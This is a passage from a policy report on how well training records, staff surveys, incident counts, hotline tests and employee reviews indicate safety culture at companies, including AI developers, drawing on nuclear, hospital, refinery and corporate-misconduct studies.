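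An AI developer that announces a check on how teams handle model weights could similarly see better behaviour than usual. It might also mistake the team most alert to auditors for the most careful one. Simulated phishing tests partly avoid this problem because employees don't know which message is the test.

### What a completion rate leaves out

Many of the more effective courses include practice. Nurses on the computer course worked through realistic problems, and people tried out the task itself in much of the training in the trials by Robson and colleagues. The single-session trials suggest that practice is not enough on its own, and none of the reviews can fully separate its effect from that of other features of good courses.

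The training that changed behaviour was also usually about something specific, such as adjusting a workstation or protecting the skin during wet work. Trainees can tell the next day whether they are doing these things, but an instruction to "act responsibly" is too vague to check this way. Similarly, a general lecture on AI risk may leave a researcher unsure which test result should make them stop.

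Feedback helped on the hospital ward, and its effect may depend on who receives it. One of the office trials gave feedback on working conditions to individuals, to their supervisors or to the whole group. Workers reported the largest changes when the whole group received the feedback, followed by supervisors and then individuals. The trial was too small to establish that order, but changes among staff followed even when only their supervisors attended the session.

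Supervisors can also teach by example. On the wards with secret observers, trainee doctors cleaned their hands 79.5% of the time when the senior doctor did so, and 18.9% when the senior doctor did not. Some of that gap probably arises because both doctors face the same conditions, such as an emergency or an empty dispenser. Even so, another online module seems unlikely to do as much as a senior doctor's example.

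A completion rate does not distinguish between a researcher who rehearses delaying a launch with their own manager in the room, and then hears what they missed, and one who watches a video about the policy. The Campbell Institute's *A Foundation for Evaluating Safety Training Effectiveness* (2023) notes that organisations often use training hours and the number of sessions as leading indicators, meaning early signs of how safe they will be. Those figures do not record the difference between the two kinds of training either.

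## Staff surveys of safety culture

Staff can often tell whether managers support people who delay a launch, which a training log doesn't show. Safety climate surveys collect their views. According to *Safety Doesn't Happen by Accident*, the researchers who introduced the idea of safety climate in 1980 meant a view that employees share. Agreement matters because one engineer's low opinion of a manager may come from a personal quarrel, but if ten engineers share it, the manager is the more likely cause.

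### From answers to a score

A survey lists statements, and staff mark how far they agree with each. Morrow, Koves and Barnes (2014), in *Exploring the relationship between safety culture and safety performance*, describe how they built one for American nuclear power plants. They started with 110 statements from industry guidance, published surveys and experts, then cut those that many people couldn't answer, that repeated others or that had little to do with the rest. This left 60 statements on nine topics, which staff rated from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). The table paraphrases one statement from each of six topics.

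| Topic | Typical statement | Average for the topic |
|---|---|---|
| Management commitment | People here regularly get rewards for reporting safety problems | 5.07 |
| Willingness to raise concerns | I'm not afraid to tell my supervisor about my own mistakes | 5.81 |
| Questioning attitude | Staff quickly notice and report conditions that could affect safety | 5.93 |
| Priority of safety | Safety comes before production targets | 5.98 |
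| Training quality | Training here teaches me what I need for my job | 5.75 |
| Personal responsibility | Raising safety concerns is part of my job | 6.54 |

Most respondents strongly agreed that raising concerns was their own responsibility. Of the topics surveyed, this one had the weakest links with plant performance. Answers that vary so little have little power to predict anything, and the same is true of a training completion rate of 98%.

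The survey answers are anonymous or confidential, so researchers average them for each team or site, after checking that colleagues broadly agree. Suppose five people in one team answer 5, 5, 6, 6 and 6, and five in another 3, 4, 7, 7 and 7. Both teams average 5.6, but only the first has a shared view. The second team's average hides two low scores from people who may know something the others don't.

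The usual check on the reliability of a site's average score compares the differences between sites with the differences among colleagues at the same site. Statisticians call this ratio *F*, and the average's reliability is 1 − 1/*F*. Researchers generally want at least 0.70. In the nuclear survey, *F* was 3.71 for the overall score, which gives a reliability of 0.73. For willingness to raise concerns, *F* was 2.06, which gives only 0.51, even with about 46 respondents per site. The average for a team of ten would usually be less reliable.

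The same figures imply that only about 6% of the variation in people's overall scores was between plants, with the rest between people at the same plant. A company's average score can therefore be a poor description of what any particular employee thinks.

### Injuries before and after the survey

Supporters hope these surveys will warn of problems before anyone is hurt. *How is safety climate formed* (He et al., 2019) calls safety climate a robust predictor of safety outcomes. But many older studies compared survey results with injuries that had already happened, so they could not show that the surveys predicted injuries.

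*Safety Climate and Injuries* (Beus, Payne and colleagues, 2010) separated studies that measured safety climate before injuries from those that measured it afterwards. Across 11 samples, groups with better climate scores tended to have fewer later injuries (a correlation of −0.24). Across ten samples, groups with more past injuries tended to have lower scores (−0.29). Beus and colleagues call the difference between the two correlations very small, and the margins of error overlap widely. An earlier meta-analysis by Clarke found that surveys were more strongly linked to later injuries than to past ones, though it mixed individual opinions with group averages. It is therefore unclear which link is stronger, but people do seem to lower their opinion of safety after injuries.

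This weakens the claim that surveys give early warning. Dangerous workplaces tend to stay dangerous, so a survey that only reflected last year's injuries would still predict next year's to some extent. Suppose injury rates in consecutive years correlate at 0.5. Given the correlation of −0.29 between survey scores and past injuries, such a survey would correlate with next year's injuries at about −0.15 (−0.29 × 0.5), but managers would learn nothing from it that they couldn't read in the injury log. Beus and colleagues found a correlation of −0.24, so the survey may add something. After removing the part that past injuries explain, a correlation of about −0.11 remains. This is only an illustration, because the 0.5 is an assumption and the other figures come from different sets of studies, but it suggests that past injuries could explain much of the survey's apparent predictive power.

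If injuries lower survey scores, years without injuries probably raise them. Staff at a developer may therefore rate safety highly because it has not yet had a serious incident.

Surveys also predicted injuries less well as researchers counted injuries over a longer period. Staff turnover, new managers or new equipment could make an old score out of date, and most AI developers change faster than most factories. For the more serious injuries that American employers must record, the correlation with survey scores was only −0.08. This doesn't support the claim that surveys predict serious harm, but the figure comes from two small samples, so it can't show that they fail to.

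The correlation also depended on what the surveys asked. Belief that management was committed to safety had the most dependable link with later injuries, at −0.30. Better scores for safety communication and procedures went with slightly *more* injuries, though with only four samples each this may be chance. Some surveys that Beus and colleagues reviewed also asked how dangerous the job was, which can inflate the correlation because people in dangerous jobs have more injuries however well their employer manages safety. An AI developer could make the same mistake by asking staff how dangerous they think its models are.

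Studies that follow workplaces over time have had mixed results. Morrow and colleagues describe a five-year study by Neal and Griffin in which a good climate predicted motivation, motivation predicted safe behaviour, and safe behaviour predicted fewer accidents the next year. The climate score itself did not predict those accidents, but climate may still matter, because each step in such a chain weakens the correlation between the first and the last. In another study of 13 offshore oil and gas installations, the correlations with accidents could have been due to chance, and they were weaker in the second year.

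Survey results are much more strongly linked to behaviour. Christian and colleagues found that safety climate correlated with safe behaviour almost as strongly as safety knowledge and motivation did. But most of this evidence, like the evidence on knowledge, comes from workers describing their own conduct.

### Nuclear power plants

In the nuclear industry, as in AI development, the worst accidents are too rare to use as a criterion. An earlier review for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission found that evidence linking safety culture to safe operation was easier to find for chemical plants than for nuclear ones. Morrow and colleagues, who worked for the regulator and an industry body, tried to provide that evidence for nuclear plants.

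In the summer of 2010, Morrow and colleagues invited about 100 randomly chosen people at each of 63 sites, or 97% of the operating sites in the country. Of the 6,333 people invited, 48% replied, and 2,876 gave usable answers. The researchers then compared each site's average survey score with 11 measures of its performance in 2010 and again in 2011. A negative correlation means sites with better scores had fewer problems.

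| Measure of performance | Same year | Next year |
|---|---|---|
| Unplanned emergency shutdowns | −0.37 | −0.27 |
| Safety complaints by staff to the regulator | −0.21 | −0.36 |
| Inspection findings that suggest a wider problem | −0.39 | −0.20 |
| Those findings that concern how staff work | −0.28 | −0.12 |
| Those findings that concern spotting and fixing problems | −0.37 | −0.27 |
| Repeated problems that still worry the regulator | −0.23 | −0.26 |
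| Level of extra oversight | −0.23 | −0.30 |
| Chemical impurities in plant systems | −0.27 | −0.45 |
| Events caused by human error | −0.36 | −0.22 |
| Power lost through unplanned events | −0.11 | −0.31 |
| Accidents to workers | 0.01 | −0.25 |

The overall score had a statistically significant correlation with six measures in the same year and seven in the next. That many would rarely occur by chance, although several of the measures overlap. The individual correlations are imprecise because the sample is only 63 sites. A correlation of −0.30 is compatible with a true value from about −0.06 to −0.51.

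Morrow and colleagues conclude that the same-year links were generally stronger and more consistent, but for the overall score the average correlation was almost identical, at −0.26 in the same year and −0.27 in the next. The next-year figures are better evidence of prediction, because the 2010 records include events that happened before the survey and may have influenced the answers.

The drop appears when all nine topics go into one statistical model. Together they significantly predicted five measures in the same year but only two (complaints to the regulator and chemical impurities) in the next. With nine topics and 63 sites, such a model can also fit chance patterns. For example, the topics appeared to explain 20% of the variation in next-year shutdowns, but only 6% after the standard adjustment for this problem. For complaints, the figure fell only from 48% to 39%.

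Staff who distrust their managers may both give low survey scores and complain to the regulator, so the link between scores and complaints is less convincing than the others. Shutdowns and impurities are more independent of the survey. Even for shutdowns and impurities, though, Morrow and colleagues did not test whether the survey improved on a forecast from the plant's own record. A regulator who already knows which plants shut down most often might learn little from the scores.

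Practitioners sometimes claim more than this evidence supports. Miller, Hammond and colleagues (2019), in *Nuclear Industry Safety Culture*, cite Beus and Morrow for the claim that safety performance improves as culture improves, but Morrow and colleagues surveyed each plant only once, so they could not observe a change in culture. *Exploratory analysis of the safety climate and safety behavior relationship* reports that when a factory repeated its survey after a year, the change in scores did not necessarily match the change in observed behaviour. If a developer's score rises from 5.2 to 5.8 after a campaign, staff may be answering the survey differently without acting any differently.

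### Hospital surveys and harm to patients

Hospitals have more data because harm to patients is common. Patients also don't work for the hospital, just as most victims of a dangerous AI model wouldn't work for its developer. Vikan, Haugen and colleagues (2023), in *The association between patient safety culture and adverse events*, found 34 studies that compared staff surveys with harm such as infections, falls and deaths. In 76% of them, better survey scores were associated with less harm.

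That count makes the evidence look stronger than it is. One of the most common questionnaires has 12 topics, and a researcher who tests 12 unrelated topics has a 46% chance of finding at least one "significant" link where none exists. Small samples can also produce extreme results. A study of seven Minnesota hospitals reported a correlation of −0.96 between staff ratings of teamwork across units and infections after colon surgery, which is implausibly close to perfect.

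The larger studies disagree with each other:

- In 52 American hospitals with nearly 58,000 surgical patients, safety climate scores did not predict deaths or complications within 30 days. Better communication with doctors did go with fewer complications.
- In 20 Norwegian hospitals with about 46,000 patients, units with worse scores had more deaths within seven days of admission.
- In 62 American emergency departments, better scores did not go with less preventable harm, but they did go with 79% more near misses that staff caught in time.

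The last result could mean that staff in a good climate catch more mistakes, or that they write more of them down.

Reviews disagree as well. A 2013 meta-analysis of ten studies found no significant link between safety culture and harm, while a broader 2017 review found that hospitals with better cultures had better outcomes. *Nurses' safety attitudes and their impact on patient outcomes in acute‐care hospitals* includes one study of deaths, which found 8% lower odds of death where safety culture was positive. A difference that size would save many lives across a health system, but a regulator could hardly use it to identify dangerous hospitals.

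A Swiss study of 1,630 nurses suggests asking about specific events instead. The nurses' safety climate scores did not predict any of six kinds of harm, but those who more often had to skip care for lack of time reported more medication errors, bloodstream infections and pneumonia. The nurses estimated the harm themselves, so pessimistic nurses may have reported more of both skipped care and harm. Even so, an AI developer might learn more by asking staff how often they skipped a planned safety test last month than by asking whether safety comes first.

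### Missing and dishonest answers

Staff may give the answers they think management wants. The average of 5.61 out of 7 in the nuclear survey is consistent with this, but also with an industry that has a fairly good safety culture. If everyone inflated their scores by the same amount, the ranking of sites would not change. But people who fear their managers have the most reason to inflate their scores, so the worst teams may look better than they are.

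Employees sometimes admit to fear in surveys. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *The Nuclear Regulatory Commission and Safety Culture* (2017) reports that surveys of the regulator's own staff found many who were afraid of reprisal. AI workers seem willing to admit it too. In a poll that Mousicos (2026) reports in *AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings*, 82% said they had kept quiet in an internal meeting about a concern over safety, capability or accuracy because speaking up felt professionally risky. A commercial agency ran the poll, so it is weak evidence of how common silence is.

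People may answer less freely when their employer runs the survey and intends to show the results to a regulator. Many employees of AI developers also own shares in the company, which gives them a reason to make it look good. Survey scores may therefore predict less well than they have in research so far once the company's reputation depends on them.

Missing answers can distort the score as badly as dishonest ones. Suppose 48% of staff reply, as in the nuclear survey, and 80% of them feel comfortable raising concerns. If only half of the staff who didn't reply feel the same, the true figure is about 64%. Response rates in the hospital studies ranged from about 40% to 95%, so scores from different hospitals may not be comparable. An auditor should ask for the response rate in each team, since a team with very few replies may have the most problems to hide.

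An outside survey avoids some of the pressure from employers. AIWI, a nonprofit that works on protections for AI employees, has invited staff at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta to answer anonymously. Respondents need not name their employer, and AIWI does not rank companies, so a regulator could not use the results to compare developers. Outsiders may also struggle to reach staff. One AI company sent AIWI a cease-and-desist letter over a campaign that asked employees about internal whistleblower channels, according to Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*

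Without surveys, the public learns what staff think mainly from journalists. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) drew on more than two dozen sources. People who talk to reporters may be more worried than their colleagues, or less afraid of being caught. A good survey could show how widespread these fears are.

### Routine injuries and catastrophic risk

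Most survey research measures safety by injuries such as cuts and falls, but a company that prevents those may still be careless about rare disasters. The nuclear study partly addresses this problem because it also covered emergency shutdowns and human error, which are closer to the causes of a nuclear accident. Survey scores correlated with both, but not with accidents to workers in the same year.

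Investigators have also blamed weak safety culture for many disasters, including the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010 and the Fukushima accident in 2011. These findings are poor evidence that surveys can predict accidents, because investigators look for weaknesses after an accident and rarely visit companies that had the same weaknesses but no accident. They also rely on documents and interviews, so a survey might have missed what they found.

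AI developers have no established measure equivalent to emergency shutdowns at nuclear plants. To show that surveys work at AI developers, someone would have to choose an early sign of severe risk, such as safety tests skipped before a launch, and show that survey scores predict it. The nuclear results are a reason to try surveys at AI developers, but they don't prove that surveys work there.

### Whether a questionnaire measures culture

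Some specialists doubt that any questionnaire can measure culture. In the psychologist Edgar Schein's widely used definition, culture consists of basic assumptions that a group has learned and teaches to new members. People often don't notice these assumptions. If everyone at a developer assumes launch dates are fixed, staff may sincerely agree in a survey that safety comes before deadlines, because they have never considered delaying a launch.

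Researchers also disagree about what to ask. The questionnaires that Beus and colleagues examined had between 3 and 69 questions. A review cited by Vikan and colleagues counted 127 questionnaires for health care alone, none of which covered all 11 main topics. Two companies can therefore both report a "safety culture score" but have measured quite different things.

A survey score can be useful without capturing the whole of a culture. If teams that distrust their managers later skip more safety tests, a compliance head can act on the survey whether or not psychologists would call what it measures culture. The survey's value then depends entirely on its predictive validity, which has been modest even in the industries that have studied it most. Morrow and colleagues themselves treat a survey as only one possible indicator and no substitute for a full assessment.

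### The anonymous survey in the EU Code

The anonymous survey in the EU Code covers comfort in raising concerns, knowledge of the channels and understanding of the safety framework. The evidence for each is different, so combining them into one score would make the result harder to interpret.

Comfort in raising concerns has the clearest precedent. In the nuclear survey, sites where staff were more willing to speak up had fewer emergency shutdowns in both years (correlations of −0.29 and −0.31) and fewer complaints to the regulator in the following year (−0.38). But willingness correlated significantly with only three of the 11 measures in each year, perhaps partly because the site averages were so unreliable.

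A survey can test whether staff know the reporting channels by asking where they would send a report. Many insiders at AI companies do not know, understand or trust their internal reporting systems, according to interviews described in *Call on AI Companies*, an appeal for published whistleblowing policies. One insider found it "uncomfortable to inquire about them directly". An anonymous survey lets people admit what they don't know without that discomfort. However, staff who know where to report may still never do so.

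Understanding of the framework is the survey measure closest to a test score. If the survey asks staff whether they understand it, most will probably say yes, much as nuclear workers agreed that safety was their responsibility. Questions about what the framework requires after a particular test result would be better, but they would still measure knowledge, which has predicted conduct poorly in other fields. AI staff may not lack knowledge, either. The University of Manchester's *AI engineers know the ethical risks presented by AI* describes an interview study in which engineers knew and cared about the risks but worked in places where raising them was bad for their careers.

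The Code's wording, that surveys "find that staff are comfortable", also seems to imply a passing score. Morrow and colleagues found no established threshold for a healthy safety culture and did not propose one. If a developer reports that 85% of its staff feel comfortable, a regulator should ask which teams the other 15% work in. A company average could easily hide a small team that decides whether a model is safe to release and is afraid to say no.

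## Incident counts, internal reports and employee reviews

Survey answers show what staff are willing to tell their employer when asked. Other evidence comes from records that don't require a survey, such as injuries, reported mistakes, hotline calls and public reviews of the employer. Most of these records exist only because somebody chose to report something, and people in a frightened team may choose not to, so the records may be less reliable than they seem.

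### How much of an injury rate is luck

The best-known of these records in American industry is the total recordable incident rate (TRIR). It is the number of injuries and illnesses that need more than first aid or keep someone from their normal work, per 200,000 hours worked, which is about a year's work for 100 full-time employees. Clients use the rate to choose contractors, and companies use it to evaluate managers.

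Hallowell, Quashne and colleagues (2021), in *The Statistical Invalidity of TRIR as a Measure of Safety Performance*, tested the total recordable incident rate (TRIR) on 15 years of monthly records from ten construction companies. They modelled each company's past rates and checked how well the model forecast later ones. Between 96% and 98% of the variation in the rate was random, and the forecasts became reasonably good only with at least 100 months of data.

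They also give an example of two invented companies. One has seven injuries in 980,000 hours, a rate of 1.4, and the other has 24 in six million hours, a rate of 0.8. The first rate is nearly twice the second, but the difference could easily be due to chance, because the 95% intervals run from 0.69 to 2.95 and from 0.54 to 1.19. To estimate a rate of 1.0 to within 0.05 either way, a company would need about 300 million hours of work, or 150,000 employees for a year.

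No AI developer is anywhere near that size, and its serious incidents are presumably rarer than cuts and sprains on a building site. Suppose a developer records three security incidents one year and six the next. If its risk stayed the same and the nine incidents fell at random across the two years, the second year would have six or more about a quarter of the time. A year with no incidents is even weaker evidence about risk, because a developer that averages one serious incident a year will still have none in 37% of years.

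Injury counts can be random in this sense even when a company's actions affect injuries. One company can be twice as safe as another without anyone being able to tell from a year's count. Injury rates can therefore still serve as a noisy measure of safety in research that pools many workplaces, as the studies of safety climate did. Hallowell and colleagues had used TRIR that way in several earlier studies, which makes their criticism of it more persuasive.

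They also found no association between a company's injury rate and deaths. This contradicts an old and influential idea, usually drawn as a pyramid, that minor and fatal accidents have the same causes and occur in fixed proportions. Deaths are rare even in construction, so a sample of ten companies might be too small to reveal a modest link. But the study doesn't support treating a falling injury rate as evidence of fewer deaths.

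### Texas City

BP made a similar assumption before the explosion at its Texas City refinery on 23 March 2005. During a start-up, a tower overfilled with flammable liquid, which burst out of a vent stack and exploded. The accident killed 15 people and injured 180, according to *The 20th Anniversary of the 2005 Fatal BP America Refinery Explosion*, a 2025 digest by the US Chemical Safety Board, which investigated the accident.

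At the board's urging, BP set up an independent panel led by former US Secretary of State James Baker. The BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007) found that the company had "primarily used injury rates" to measure process safety, which means preventing fires, explosions and leaks of dangerous chemicals. BP's injury rates had improved significantly, and its managers mistakenly took this as a sign that process safety was acceptable. A campaign to make people hold the handrail can reduce injuries without reducing the risk of overfilling a tower.

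BP had some more relevant figures, but the panel concluded that the company apparently did not understand or accept what they indicated about the risk of a major accident. Managers also combined the figures as they passed them up, so formal reports at the level above the refineries no longer showed each refinery separately.

The panel also found that relying too much on computer-based courses had contributed to inadequate process safety training at most of BP's five American refineries. Completion rates would not have shown that the training was inadequate. The panel found too that BP's safety audits had concentrated on whether the legally required systems were in place. BP does not appear to have used the audits to find out whether those systems worked.

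The Chemical Safety Board says relying on injury rates was typical of the industry at the time, and in 2012 it found that the same focus had contributed to the Deepwater Horizon disaster. BP and Transocean, which operated the rig, had concentrated on matters such as worker injury rates rather than the dangers of drilling a complex well, as Insurance Journal (2012) reported. Investigators reached these findings with hindsight, but the two disasters show that a company can have a good injury rate and still face a very high risk of an explosion.

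The oil industry has since changed what it counts. A standard published in 2010 sorts process safety indicators into four tiers. The first two are suitable for public reporting and the others for use inside a plant. BP began to track leaks, fires and overdue inspections. Overdue inspections are useful to count because they happen far more often than explosions and concern the same hazard. *Going Beyond TRIR to Measure and Improve Safety and Health Performance* (2026), a podcast from the American Society of Safety Professionals, discusses a similar approach for other workplaces, in which assessors look at the hazards with the most energy and check whether the controls on them work.

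### Injuries that nobody reports

A low count may also mean that workers are hiding injuries. GAO, which audits the US government for Congress, estimated from a 2010 survey that 22% of American manufacturers rewarded workers for low injury rates and almost 70% had demerit systems for disciplining workers. Insurance Journal reported in May 2012 that experts had told GAO that workers may not report an injury when the reward is large and the injury is minor or easy to hide. Team rewards can discourage reporting even more, since one person's report costs all their colleagues the bonus.

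The best survey on this point links under-reporting more strongly to punishment than to rewards. For *Safety, Incentives, and the Reporting of Work-Related Injuries Among Union Carpenters*, Lipscomb, Nolan and colleagues (2013) surveyed 1,020 apprentices anonymously. About a third said workers on their site rarely or never reported injuries, according to the trade magazine ISHN. Reporting was 50% less common where employers disciplined people for getting hurt. Apart from this, the researchers found "minimal evidence" that incentive programmes were linked to reporting.

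The apprentices described their sites at a single point in time, and a harsh manager may discourage reports in many ways besides formal discipline. Small rewards may have little effect either way. Still, many of the apprentices mentioned this fear. An AI developer that punishes whoever causes a security incident should expect that some engineers who post a password in the wrong place will delete it and say nothing. The company's incident count would then fall, even though anyone who had copied the password could still use it.

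### When better teams report more errors

*Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done* (Edmondson, 1996) found that, across eight hospital units, detected drug error rates were higher where staff gave their nurse manager and their unit better ratings. Amy Edmondson had set out to show that teams with better leadership and relationships made fewer of these errors.

According to Edmondson, the detected error rate depends on both how many errors people make and how willing they are to report them. Harvard Magazine's *Secret Errors Kill* reports that managers in some units treated mistakes as misbehaviour, and one nurse who had made an error felt treated "like a two-year-old who had been bad". In other units, managers discussed their own mistakes, and staff trusted colleagues not to make them feel worse.

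The study covered only eight units and could not directly show that the open units made no more errors than the rest. It is still useful, mainly as a warning about how to read a count. The number of reports equals the number of events multiplied by the share that people report. The table shows two invented teams.

| | Errors made | Share reported | Reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open team | 20 | 80% | 16 |
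| Fearful team | 40 | 25% | 10 |

A manager who sees only the last column will praise the wrong team. A rise in reports over time is just as ambiguous. Suppose a team's reports double in a year. If staff reported 20% of errors in both years, errors doubled too. If the share reported rose from 20% to 40%, the number of errors stayed the same, and if it rose to 60%, errors fell by a third. To interpret the rise, a company needs to know either how many errors there were or what share of them staff reported.

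Companies can sometimes estimate the share of incidents that staff report by using a second record that doesn't rely on staff reports. If system logs show 50 occasions on which someone ran a model without a required check, and staff reported 10 of them, the share is 20%. Simulated phishing tests measure the share more directly, because the employer knows how many fake emails it sent. The estimate applies only to the kind of event that the second record captures, since people who readily report a suspicious email may never report their own manager.

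If reports of near misses rise while serious harm, which is harder to hide, stays flat or falls, better reporting is a more likely explanation than worse safety. Better reporting may also explain why American emergency departments with a better safety climate had more near misses.

### Whistleblowing reports and lawsuits

The number of misconduct reports is ambiguous in the same way. If calls to the ethics hotline double, the board may conclude that the company is in serious trouble. *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (Stubben and Welch, 2020) tested that conclusion using nearly two million internal reports from more than 1,000 listed American companies. The reports came from a firm that runs hotlines for other companies and covered matters such as theft, harassment and financial manipulation.

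Companies with more internal reports later faced fewer lawsuits and government fines, and paid smaller amounts. In *Internal Whistleblowing's Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements* (2018), Stubben and Welch argue that a large number of reports shows that managers are trying to deal with problems early. An employee who gets an answer inside the company has less reason to go to a lawyer or a regulator.

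That is plausible, but companies with many reports may differ from others in ways that also keep them out of court. According to an article on the findings reposted by NAVEX Global (2018), the hotline provider, heavy users of internal reporting were typically more profitable and had been in business longer. Profitable firms can afford better lawyers and have less reason to cut corners. Fair managers probably encourage people to speak up and also break fewer laws, and researchers can't reliably adjust for managers' fairness. Every company in the data had also paid for a reporting system, so the results may not apply to companies that haven't.

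In *Whistleblower Hotlines*, a blog post for internal auditors, Pelletier (2019) calls the study evidence of "a clear return on investment". This goes too far because it assumes that the reports themselves prevented lawsuits. If good management explains both the higher number of reports and the lower number of lawsuits, a company that bought a hotline but kept its bad managers would gain little. In a separate answer on whistleblower protection, U4 more carefully describes the result as an inverse association.

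The study is more useful as evidence against aiming for zero reports. Many compliance officers told Stubben and Welch that their executives had this goal. A company can reach it by not telling staff that the hotline exists, or by making them afraid to use it, so the worst-run companies can reach it most easily. The same article cites a 2014 survey in which nearly 30% of managers said their company actively discouraged whistleblowing.

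Companies with more internal reports have fewer lawsuits on average, but that doesn't mean a regulator should reward companies for a high number. If it did, managers could raise the number by logging every question about holiday pay as a report. The average also gives a board no good reason to welcome 30 reports about the same team. The volume is evidence that people use the channel, but the content of the reports may be evidence of a serious problem.

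### Calling the hotline

A company may receive no reports because it has no problems, because staff are afraid to report them, or because its hotline doesn't work. Eugene Soltes, who with Hui Chen criticised companies' use of completion rates, investigated the third possibility in *The Difficulty of Being Good* (2018). In a seeded test of companies rather than their staff, Soltes contacted the hotlines of nearly 250 companies with four invented concerns, about manipulated accounts, bribery, harassment and discrimination. Each message described possible misconduct and asked what to do.

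One company in five had at least one obstacle on its phone, web or email channel. Soltes found twelve kinds of obstacle, including dead phone lines, bounced emails and links to the wrong page. Some would have blocked a report on that channel, although the employee might have got through by another route. An auditor who read only the company's policy would have recorded that it had a hotline and missed the obstacle.

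The companies did better once a message arrived, with more than 90% responding in a timely way. This counts against the common suspicion that hotlines exist only to protect companies from liability. Most asked for more details before giving advice. On the bribery question, however, companies that other data suggested had weak internal controls tended to say, without asking for more details, that the employee could go ahead.

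About 13% of companies discouraged anonymous reports, for instance by urging callers to give their names. The practice was more common among companies with likely control weaknesses or several recent regulatory violations. Those violations came first, so the pattern doesn't show that discouraging anonymity predicts new ones. A regulator might still treat the practice as a warning sign, since anyone can read a hotline's instructions. Soltes also found that a company's characteristics explained fairly little about how it answered a given question.

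A company may also reply promptly to a report without investigating it. Soltes quotes a manager at the security company ADT, where a hotline received over 100 allegations of fraud a year but nobody investigated them adequately before 2014. One investigation later found that the hotline had received more than seven calls over two years about a scheme that cost the company more than $100,000. The loss might have been only $7,000 if someone had followed up on the first call.

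Soltes published this research as *Paper Versus Practice* (2020). The test is easy to repeat. Soltes suggests that the FBI could call a company's hotline before prosecutors give the company credit for having one, and a head of compliance could make the same call. Nobody has yet shown that companies whose hotlines pass have less misconduct later. But a failed test is still informative, because a dead phone line is a fault in itself and makes the number of calls meaningless.

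### Forecasting misconduct from employee reviews

Employees who don't trust the hotline may still complain in public on Glassdoor, a website where people anonymously review their employers' managers, pay and working conditions. In *Tone at the Bottom*, Campbell and Shang (2021) reasoned that knowledge of misconduct and the conditions that encourage it is often widespread among staff, and would show up in these reviews even when nobody reports a specific offence.

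Wadds' *Glassdoor reviews as a signal of corporate misconduct* describes a study in which researchers collected reviews of more than 4,000 listed companies from 2008 to 2016 and extracted a vocabulary of over 11,500 words. They used a statistical model to identify which words tended to come before a violation recorded in Violation Tracker, a database of corporate penalties run by the nonprofit Good Jobs First. The words that pointed to higher risk included "favoritism", "harass", "hostile", "strict" and "bureaucracy". A company's risk score depends on how much its reviews use such words.

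With that many words, a model can easily pick up patterns that arise by chance. If none of 11,500 words were really connected with misconduct, about 575 would still pass the usual 5% significance test. The remedy is to test the model out of sample, on cases not used to build it, where real patterns should persist and chance ones will usually disappear.

Campbell and Shang's scores passed this test. According to the journal version of *Tone at the Bottom* (2022), the scores separated companies with high and low risk and improved out-of-sample predictions of misconduct beyond those based on facts such as a company's size, performance and past violations. Nobody made this comparison in the nuclear survey.

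The scores predicted misconduct at least a year ahead. They also tracked the misconduct at Wells Fargo from 2009 to 2013, before the bank's two million fake accounts became a public scandal in 2016. Wells Fargo is a famous case picked after the fact, so it is much weaker evidence than the test on thousands of companies. But it shows why the method could be useful, because the bank's officers did nothing about the numerous reports of fake accounts that its own hotline had received.

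Employees' overall ratings of their employer are a simpler measure that also carries some information. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Financial Misconduct and Changes in Employee Satisfaction* describes a study in which ratings fell by 0.20 standard deviations while financial misconduct was under way. The fall was concentrated among older employees, people in the headquarters' home state and those more likely to be managers, who were presumably better placed to know about the misconduct. The drop is small, and a bad year or an unpopular reorganisation could easily produce a larger one.

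Even a good score will mostly flag companies that do nothing wrong. Suppose 5% of 4,000 companies, or 200, will commit a recorded violation next year, and the 400 with the highest scores are three times as likely as average to do so. Then 60 of those 400 will commit a recorded violation and 340 won't. The score would be very helpful to a regulator choosing which companies to inspect, since a visit to one of the 400 would be three times as likely to reach a violator as a visit to a company picked at random. But it would be unfair to penalise a company for its score alone.

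The criterion has weaknesses too. The database contains only detected violations, and unhappy employees may both write hostile reviews and complain to the authorities, so the model may partly predict which companies get caught. Words such as "harass" and "favoritism" also suggest that the model partly detects disputes about how companies treat their staff, which are very different from skipped safety tests. If regulators started to use these scores openly, companies could ask contented employees to post reviews.

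### Company forecasts and individual conduct

The evidence for incident counts, internal reports and employee reviews differs mainly in whether anyone has tested them on new cases. None of the tests concerned an individual's conduct.

| Record | Level studied | Compared with | Result on new cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injury rate | Company | Its later injury rate | Poor without 100 months of data |
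| Reported errors | Team | Staff ratings of the team and its manager | Not tested |
| Whistleblowing reports | Company | Later lawsuits and fines | Not tested |
| Response of the hotline | Company | Control weaknesses and past violations | Not tested |
| Words in employee reviews | Company | Later recorded violations | Better than forecasts without them |

Only the review text has shown useful predictive power out of sample, and only for whole companies. A compliance head can't use the result to decide which team to investigate, because the words that distinguish badly run banks from well-run ones may not do the same for teams within a bank. Most teams would also have too few reviews to score. Trying to identify who wrote the hostile reviews would discourage employees from writing more.

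Campbell and Shang could train their model because government agencies had recorded thousands of violations by thousands of companies. A regulator comparing AI developers would have almost no data to train one on, because there are only a handful of leading developers and no comparable record of the safety tests they have skipped. Applying the existing scores to them would mean assuming that the words in employee reviews that precede a fine for harassment or fake accounts also precede a reckless launch.

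## Which indicators could work at an AI developer

A regulator could compare skipped safety tests across developers only if the developers recorded them and agreed on what counts as skipping. The same is true of any other conduct that an indicator is meant to predict. The table lists five kinds of conduct that matter at an AI developer. Most developers probably already have some of these records, scattered across systems built for other purposes.

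| Conduct | Record that would show it | Who mainly decides |
|---|---|---|
| Protecting model weights and credentials | Access logs, passwords left in code or chat, people who kept access after changing jobs | Individual staff, and managers who grant access |
| Running required evaluations before a release or internal use | When each test finished, which version it covered, and when people first used the model | Researchers run the tests, executives set the launch date |
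| Keeping monitoring switched on | Changes to the settings, and the share of model use that the monitors covered | Engineers and their managers |
| Escalating warning signs | When someone first noticed an odd result, and when a person with power to act heard of it | Individual staff and their managers |
| Reporting incidents promptly | Dates of the incident, its discovery, the internal report and the notice to outsiders | Staff for internal reports, executives and lawyers for outside ones |

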